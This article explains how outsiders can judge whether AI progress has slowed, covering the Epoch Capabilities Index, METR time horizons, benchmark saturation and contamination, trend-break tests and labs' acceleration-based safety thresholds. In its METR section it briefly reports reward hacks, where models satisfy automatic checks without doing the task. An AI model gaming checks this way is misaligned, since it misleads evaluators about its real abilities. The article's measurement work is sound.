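# Telling real slowdowns in AI progress from noise in public signals

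## What a slowdown is and which signs of it the public can see

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth in what AI systems can do, such as the questions they answer correctly, the programs they write and the length of the jobs they finish without help. Most of the leading systems are large language models, programs that learn to predict text. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. Staff at those companies can follow the next model's development, but everyone else relies on indirect signs such as test scores, launch dates, leaks, spending plans, job adverts and user numbers. Commentators have more than once announced a slowdown based on such signs when none was under way.

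### Level, rate and change of rate

The capability frontier is the best performance that any AI model has reached by a given date. Like a world record, it can stand still for months but cannot fall, so a disappointing launch leaves it unchanged. The public frontier is set by the best released model, and the internal frontier by the best model that a company has not released. Outsiders can measure only the public frontier.

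The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one ability score per model. The ECI frontier reached a level of 162.48 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It had been rising at a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found a rate of only 6 points a year for models of the older kind, so the rate itself changed. A claim of a slowdown is also about a change in the rate, and a high score or a string of new records is not enough to settle it.

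A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which the capability frontier rises, so the frontier can keep rising during one. If the ECI frontier went on climbing at 5 points a year instead of 14, that would be a plateau, even though companies would still announce new records.

A trend break is a date at which the slope of a trend line rises or falls by more than measurement error can explain. The date is an estimate that depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Sorting the models by type instead gives 6 and 14 points a year, with the faster pace starting in September. Both methods show the pace roughly doubling, so that result is more reliable than the exact rates or date. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its test for accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration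 may be gradual.

### Why a plateau, a weak launch and a quiet month look alike

Suppose the public frontier is at 160 points in January and has been rising by 12 points a year, with a new model adding 3 points every three months. Here are three ways the year might depart from that trend. In the first, the company due to launch in April holds its model back, and nobody releases anything until July. In the second, the April model adds only 1 point, and the July model makes up the shortfall. In the third, progress has really slowed to 4 points a year, and each new model adds only 1 point.

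| | Steady trend | Late launch | Weak launch | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| April | 163 | 160 | 161 | 161 |
| May | 163 | 160 | 161 | 161 |
| July | 166 | 166 | 166 | 162 |
| October | 169 | 169 | 169 | 163 |
| January | 172 | 172 | 172 | 164 |

In April and May the dud and the plateau produce identical figures, and the late launch looks worse than either. Measurement error makes the cases even harder to distinguish. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way, so on a scale like this one a reading of 160 is hard to tell from one of 163. The plateau trails the other years by 4 points in July and by 6 in October, and only then is the case fairly clear. This plateau is also a severe one, with the rate of progress cut by two thirds. If the rate had only halved, the gap in July would have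 been 3 points.

In the summer of 2026, twelve weeks passed without a released model beating Claude Fable 5's score, according to the data Epoch AI had gathered by 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within a point and a half. By then the trend line had risen to about 165. But Epoch AI also draws a band around the line, the range in which it expects the next record to fall nine times out of ten, and the bottom of that band was at about 162, so twelve weeks without a new record was still compatible with an unchanged trend. By late 2026 Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, had the frontier at 174, about five points above the line.

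### From money to users

Building more capable AI starts with money, which companies raise or earn and then spend on chips, data centres to house them and electricity. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, counts all of these as inputs and reports on them separately from what models can do.

The chips then carry out a training run, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for successful answers or actions. This kind of training accompanied the rise of reasoning models. Computing power is only one factor in the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. So a company can slow its spending and keep progressing at the same pace if its researchers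 find enough improvements, or fall behind despite steady spending if they don't.

After a training run ends, the company may use the new model to work on its own code for months before anyone outside hears of it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, would ideally date each model from the day it became available internally, but companies do not always publish that date and could also delay a release on purpose.

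After the release, outsiders run benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being useful at saturation, when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ECI pools many benchmarks (Epoch AI started with nearly 40), so it stays informative as long as the best models can still improve on some of them. The other widely used measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert needs. Anterola and colleagues judged in 2026 that this measure was itself close to saturation, because the best models still failed few of METR's tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting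 harder to measure.

Users come last in the chain. They need time to try a model, trust it and build it into their work before they pay for it. Their payments then help buy more chips, which are the start of the chain. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026 so far.

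The signs therefore appear at different times. Spending, chip orders, building work and hiring change before capability does, often by a year or more, and leaks about a troubled training run come months before. Launches and benchmark scores change along with the best public models, but trail the best models inside the labs. Usage, revenue and productivity figures come later, and can keep rising through a plateau while customers catch up with last year's models. Revenue is both late evidence about the models already on sale and early evidence about the budget for the next ones.

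The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a scenario from Anthropic in which the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, where each further step yields less, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. A chip shortage would show up first in spending and construction. An S-curve might not show up in budgets at all, and outsiders would learn of it from several disappointing launches in a row. Anthropic thought the scenario unlikely because it had seen no flattening so far.

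Three confounds recur along the whole chain:

- Seasonality is a rise or fall that returns at the same time each year, as when students use chatbots less in the summer holidays.
- Publicity cycles bunch announcements together: OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI and Meta both did so on 9 July, which makes a single day look like a surge.
- Selective disclosure means publishing the results that favour the publisher, or suit its timing, and withholding others. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts, it thought a factor above 2 plausible.

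### The pace of progress as a safety trigger

The largest companies have tied precautions to the pace of progress, so a company that mistakes noise for a speed-up takes expensive measures early, and one that dismisses a real speed-up as noise takes them late or not at all. These policies respond to the worry that AI will automate AI research, and that all other dangers will then arrive faster than the defences against them.

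Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' wordings. OpenAI's trigger is a model that brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace. From these, Anterola and colleagues derive a rule that all three companies could accept, under which a model crosses the threshold if it speeds AI progress up to at least five times the trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the normal pace add twelve months' worth of extra progress, the same as a year at double pace.

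To apply the rule, take a company's newest best model and one at least three months older, and divide the gain in ECI points by the time between them:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

r reaches the threshold when it is at least 5 times the baseline rate, r₀. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If it moved forward with the data, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and a break might never appear.

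Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a gain of 43.6 points a year. For the baseline they used the gain between two older Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so the model did not cross the threshold. This result depends heavily on the baseline. With the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, the ratio would exceed 7 and the model would have crossed. The two versions of the index are not strictly comparable, so this second calculation is only an illustration.

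Anthropic has revised the wording of its threshold several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers' work is only one input, alongside computing power for experiments, and Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up that work perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the pace must be double what the company would expect without AI's help. It must also be double the fastest pace the company saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to extra staff or chips. In the company's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means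 81-fold growth. The plans attached to the threshold include ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

The clause became relevant in November 2026, after METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before (AP, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with the trigger of 2 well inside it. Outsiders cannot narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),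 METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that filing with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible, since the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall direction. But an outsider who could test only the released model could not have confirmed the expected pace or the date on which it changed.

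## How benchmark scores become a trend line

A benchmark score is a percentage, and a percentage cannot pass 100. Ability has no such limit, so a chart of scores bends even when the models improve at a constant pace. Working out how much of the bend comes from the scale takes a formula that links score to ability. In the paper behind the ECI, Epoch AI uses this one:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how fast scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

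### Steady progress on a curved scale

Suppose the best model gains one unit of ability every half-year and takes two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. The older benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and the newer one a difficulty of 4.

| Time | Ability | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 6 months | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 12 months | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 18 months | 3 | 95% | 27% |
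| 24 months | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The two columns show the same models improving at the same pace. On the older benchmark, their gains shrink from 23 points to 15, then 7, then 3, which would look like a plateau by the second year on a plot. On the newer one, the gains grow from 3 points to 7, then 15, then 23, which looks like a take-off.

Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), undoes the curve and gives back α(C − D). The older benchmark's scores then become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, apart from rounding. But this works badly near 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 units of ability at 50% and 0.7 units at 98%, which is four months of progress in this example. A lucky guess or a badly worded question can therefore create four months of apparent progress or hide four months of real progress.

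The true ceiling is also often lower than 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 had 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and in the past year companies have stopped reporting their scores. If 100% were attainable, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would be a gain of about 0.4 units of ability (with a slope of 1), but with a ceiling of 93.5% the gain is about 0.8.

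### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mostly from AI companies' model reports and widely cited papers. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error expected in that gap, given the size of the test. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it approaches 1 as the top five scores converge. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which means the gap was less than 0.6 standard errors. In 14 of those 29 it was at least 0.9, which means the gap was at most about a third of a standard error.

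The figure of 29 depends on how the standard error is calculated. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root to keep the largest tests from dominating. For a score of 90% on a test of 10,000 questions, this gives a standard error of 3 points instead of the usual 0.3. When they used the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bins. Using the actual number can only lower the index, so the count would be below 29. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore more reliable than the count.

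Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from what they call stagnation, where the top models score close together but well below the ceiling. Five models stuck at 40%, for example, have not solved the task, but they may share a limit that a new kind of model would remove. Step-by-step reasoning or tool use removed such limits on some earlier benchmarks. The index cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, and from outside, a stagnant benchmark looks more like a real plateau than a saturated one does.

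A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation better than anything else in the data. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had already saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, though that trend is too weak to be statistically significant. Because a benchmark can lose much of its use within two years of publication, a flat line on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a slowdown until someone has checked how many of its questions the best models still get wrong.

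### Harder tests, leaked questions and changed set-ups

When researchers retire a saturated benchmark, they replace it with a harder one, on which scores start near the bottom of the curve. Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author helped write, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%, by Lee's account. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 had scored 44.7%. The top score therefore rose 31 points in a little over a year, whereas MMLU scores rose less than 4 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. A chart of the raw scores would make AI progress appear to stall until 2025 and then jump. Once the scores are converted with the formula, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is between two and four and a half times the gain on MMLU, depending on the ceiling assumed for MMLU, rather than eight times. This estimate also relies on a guess that the two benchmarks have the same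 slope.

Another source of false leaps is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, appear in the text a model trained on. If a model that would otherwise score 50% has memorised the answers to a leaked fifth of the questions, it scores 60%. The formula converts those ten points into 0.4 units, about ten weeks of progress in the example above. The gain happens once, when the first contaminated model arrives, so it appears on a chart as a step.

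Flawed questions can hold scores down, which can look like a limit on models' ability. Akhtar and colleagues recount OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions. The same scores also increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code was in a model's training data.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not prevent saturation. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, though only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. They suggest that companies tune their models to a familiar type of question even without seeing the questions themselves.

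A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the amount of computing the model may use on each answer, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI keeps this set-up constant in the tests it runs itself, but the scores it gathers from elsewhere often come from different scaffolds for different models. If a company improves its scaffold between two launches, part of the gain it reports will come from the scaffold. A trend line drawn from launch-day scores therefore reflects changes in set-up as well as changes in the models.

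### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI can place models that never took the same test on one scale. For example, suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and never takes the new one. Model B scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and model C takes only the new test and scores 73%. If both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B's 27% implies that the new test has a difficulty of 3, one unit above B's ability. C's 73% implies an ability of 4, one unit above that difficulty. C is therefore four units above A, although they have no test in common, and the comparison depends entirely on B's scores.

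Epoch AI did the same with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark. It had first dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link the benchmarks only weakly. It then used a least-squares fit to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the formula's predictions closest to all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values.

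Many combinations of abilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else relative to it. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same method with different units.

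Epoch AI estimated the models' abilities without using release dates, then plotted them against time. The frontier rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The straight line is reassuring because nothing in the method forces it, but even with several years of data, the yearly rate is uncertain by about 20% in either direction.

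The index has weaknesses that matter when interpreting a new record. Most models score close to zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks. The curve relating capability to score is flat there, so a score gives little information about how far a model's capability falls below the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI thinks its fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which matter most for placing the newest models because older benchmarks have saturated. The fit estimates everything jointly, so later scores can change the figures for models released long before.

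The choice of benchmarks matters too, because models from different companies have different strengths. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Adding a coding benchmark would lift Anthropic's position a little without any model changing, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Predicted and actual scores agree fairly well (the average R², the share of variation that the formula accounts for, is 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores), so these effects are small compared with a year of progress, but not compared with the gap between two rival launches.

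### How METR computes a time horizon

Until November 2026, METR measured time horizons on a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has a result that software can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks while being timed, typically with four attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

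The model then attempts every task six times. METR's reviewers look for reward hacks, tricks that satisfy the automatic check without doing the job, and correct the scores where they find them. The last step is to fit a curve. If p is the chance of success and t the human time in minutes, the basic version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model's results. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half. For a model with a = 6 and b = 1, that is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same model would succeed at 88% of 16-minute tasks and at 12% of tasks that take a person a little over four hours.

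This is the ability formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so equal steps in ability multiply the time horizon by equal factors. In the example, each unit of ability doubles the horizon. METR's exponential and Epoch AI's straight line can therefore describe the same progress. Epoch AI found that its ability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85.

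A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

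METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by refitting METR's data for 26 models with a flexible curve. The straight line held over most of the range, but their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks at the two ends of that stretch are about equally hard for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's line did. They did not dispute the exponential trend itself.

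### When the tasks run out

To place a model on the trend line, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026 it had too few tasks that models couldn't do. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, but had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. By February, METR (2026) was calling the new version nearly saturated.

Saturation squeezes scores together on an ordinary benchmark, but on METR's it makes the error much larger. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any task the model attempted. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. The interval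 covers more than three and a half doublings, which is well over a year of progress at the pace METR was then measuring.

At face value, the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 was a large speed-up, since the previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with half that horizon. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she doesn't take the 12 hours literally but concludes that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Both reactions are reasonable, because the measurement was good evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors but poor evidence of how much better.

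In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its suite gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but produced no horizon, because it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of extra information from Anthropic. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended with the May entry. A reader in October would have seen a five-month gap caused by a shortage of hard tasks.

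METR released the replacement suite on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some of these call for judgment, and models did worse on them than on coding. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

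The fall in the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 does not show that progress sped up in 2026, because a revision of METR's test suite has moved the figure by more than that before. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months since 2019. For the period since 2023, the original suite gave 165 days, and the enlarged suite of January 2026 gave 131 days, or 4.3 months. That drop of a fifth came from changes in the tasks, the testing software and the set of models included, while the drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is about a sixth. The 3.6-month figure does count against a slowdown, because a plateau would have lengthened the doubling time.

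*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent check by a pseudonymous analyst, suggests that the trend's slope is more reliable than its individual points. It reworks the human timings, which METR treats as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the timings for long tasks would be too short, and the slope would be wrong as well.

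### Whether the units mean anything

Reading the pace of progress from a trend line assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that they don't, for the ECI, for time horizons or for any other measure. He contrasts these measures with temperature, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Nobody has found a unit of AI ability with that property. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but claims of "hitting the wall" or "a big leap" depend on how much better.

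On METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of a little over 5 hours and Opus 4.6 has one of about 12. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all the progress before it, but measured in doublings, it is about one eleventh of the distance from GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, to Opus 4.5. Both scales are valid, and the data don't determine which one to use.

The ECI has a less visible version of the same problem. The spacing between its scores comes from the logistic function, which Epoch AI chose because it is simple and conventional. Under that function, on every benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Lewis notes that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a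 plain ranking of the models, which he does not find damning in itself. But a ranking would be a poor measure of pace, because a company could make progress look faster by splitting one new model into a hundred small releases.

Lewis's more serious worry is that the two main measures could share a fault. People who write benchmarks aim them at current models and the ones expected next. If models slowed down while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would keep climbing quickly and the index might show steady progress. The fitted slopes are supposed to correct for this, but this works only if all benchmarks have curves of the same shape. The ECI's 2024 speed-up also appeared in METR's time horizons, whose growth quickened by a factor of about 1.75, but Lewis suspects that the same artefact may have produced both.

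To judge whether progress has slowed, an outsider needs a scale that stays the same from year to year, so they can compare this year's rise with last year's. They don't need to know how much smarter a model has become. Time horizons have an outside anchor in human working time, and Nguyen and Fithian found that, apart from the flat stretch, difficulty for an AI closely follows the logarithm of that time. A straight line that has lasted for years on a fixed scale is useful for prediction even if the units have no deeper meaning. A new model that falls short of the line is informative on any scale, at least if the shortfall is bigger than the error.

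The only distortion anyone has found is the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer horizons take less improvement, and it doesn't explain the 2024 speed-up either. On Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. Most of that rise crossed the flat stretch. From o1 to GPT-5, which reached 3 hours in August 2025, the doubling time was under four months, on a part of the scale where each doubling takes the full amount of improvement. Correcting for the flat stretch would make the earlier progress slower and the speed-up larger. That leaves Lewis's suspicion about the benchmarks themselves. More tasks of the same kind won't settle it, because both measures rest mainly on self-contained problems with answers that software can check.

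## How to test whether the trend has bent

Scores scatter around any trend line, so the newest few nearly always seem to show progress speeding up or slowing down. To test for a trend break, an analyst fits the same scores with a straight line and with a line that bends, then checks whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. The difficulty is in the data, because only a handful of models set records each year and each score could be off by a couple of points.

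### A line with one bend

The usual method joins two straight segments at a breakpoint. If t is the date, T the date of the breakpoint and y the score, the formula is

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterward. The ratio (b + c) / b is 1 if the pace held steady, 2 if it doubled and 0.5 if it halved. Because T is unknown, the computer tries thousands of dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

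Epoch AI found the speed-up of 2024 by taking ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, keeping the 17 that had set a record, and trying 5,000 possible breakpoints. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024.

A bent line has two more adjustable numbers than a straight one (c and T), so it always fits at least as well. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the AIC and the BIC, standard measures that penalise each adjustable number. The bent line scored better on both, with odds of about 13 to 1 on the AIC and 6 to 1 on the BIC. Those odds are probably too high, because searching over thousands of dates gives the bent line more chances to fit noise than the penalty for one extra number accounts for. Epoch AI also redrew the data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line still scored better about 90% of the time on the AIC and 80% on the BIC. Redrawing also gave a range for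 each estimate.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The evidence that the pace quickened is fairly good, but the break could have come at any point in a 17-month span, and the pace could have risen by as little as a third or as much as tripled. Other versions of the data give similar ratios. In the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, Epoch AI got a ratio of 1.95 with models from 2023 onwards and 1.7 with older models added. Epoch AI counted an acceleration as detected only when the ratio exceeded 2, so its test would have missed the largest change of pace in the record.

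METR's time horizons show the same thing less formally. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The intervals do not quite overlap. The comparison understates the change because the longer period includes most of the shorter one.

The April 2024 break date is not evidence against reasoning models as the cause, even though its interval ends in August and OpenAI didn't release the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, until 12 September. The formula forces the two segments to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the line can only fit the jump by steepening too early. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of a little over 3 points would move the apparent bend back five months, from September to April. In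 Epoch AI's later data, o1-mini scored 136.6, about 4 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model released that month, which is enough to account for the whole discrepancy.

### Judging curves by what they predict

Fitting curves to all the data favors flexible ones. The alternative is to fit each curve to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

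Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line with one optional bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. The most extreme of these five was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the following months. It then added one observation at a time and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. It had chosen the error over the next six months as its main measure beforehand, which kept it from picking whichever period made a preferred curve look best.

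Three of the four measures had sped up. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the measures, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. Two straight lines and a hyperbola can fit the past two years similarly well but give very different forecasts for the next two.

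On WeirdML, a single straight line with no break predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark is unusually restrictive, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The speed-up may therefore have been narrow, or the test may have been too weak to detect it on WeirdML. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of coding and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers.

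The choice of curves also limited what the study could find. The straight line can't bend and the five smooth curves can only bend upwards, so only the line with an optional bend and the pair of separate lines could have shown a slowdown. The choice was reasonable for a study of whether progress had accelerated, but someone looking for a plateau would need to add curves that flatten, such as an S-curve.

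### Why counting only record-setters biases the test

Most trend lines use only models that set a record on release, but a record is partly luck. Suppose progress stopped and companies released twelve equally capable models over a year, each with a random error in its score that has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the first would score about right, the best would score 3.3 points too high, and about three would set records, including the first. A chart of those records would show the frontier rising even though nothing had improved. With 24 releases, the best score would be 3.9 points too high, so more frequent releases alone make progress look faster.

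This bias is small while progress is fast, because most new flagship models would beat the old record without luck. It grows as progress slows, which is when an accurate test matters most.

Leaving out models that narrowly missed a record also discards the best evidence of a slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, four models set records in the first seven months of 2026, from GPT-5.3 Codex in February to Claude Fable 5 in June, and a line through their scores rises by about 19 points a year. If the line also includes the two strongest models of July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, neither of which set a record, it rises by about 11. The first slope looks like an acceleration and the second like a slowdown, but both are compatible with an unchanged 14 points a year, because with so few scores the standard errors (the typical size of the error in an estimate) are about 8 and 5 points a year.

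A rule for which models count, fixed before the scores arrive, removes most of this freedom. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only the record-setters;
- every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever it scored;
- the best score available on each day;
- the same daily series, with a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

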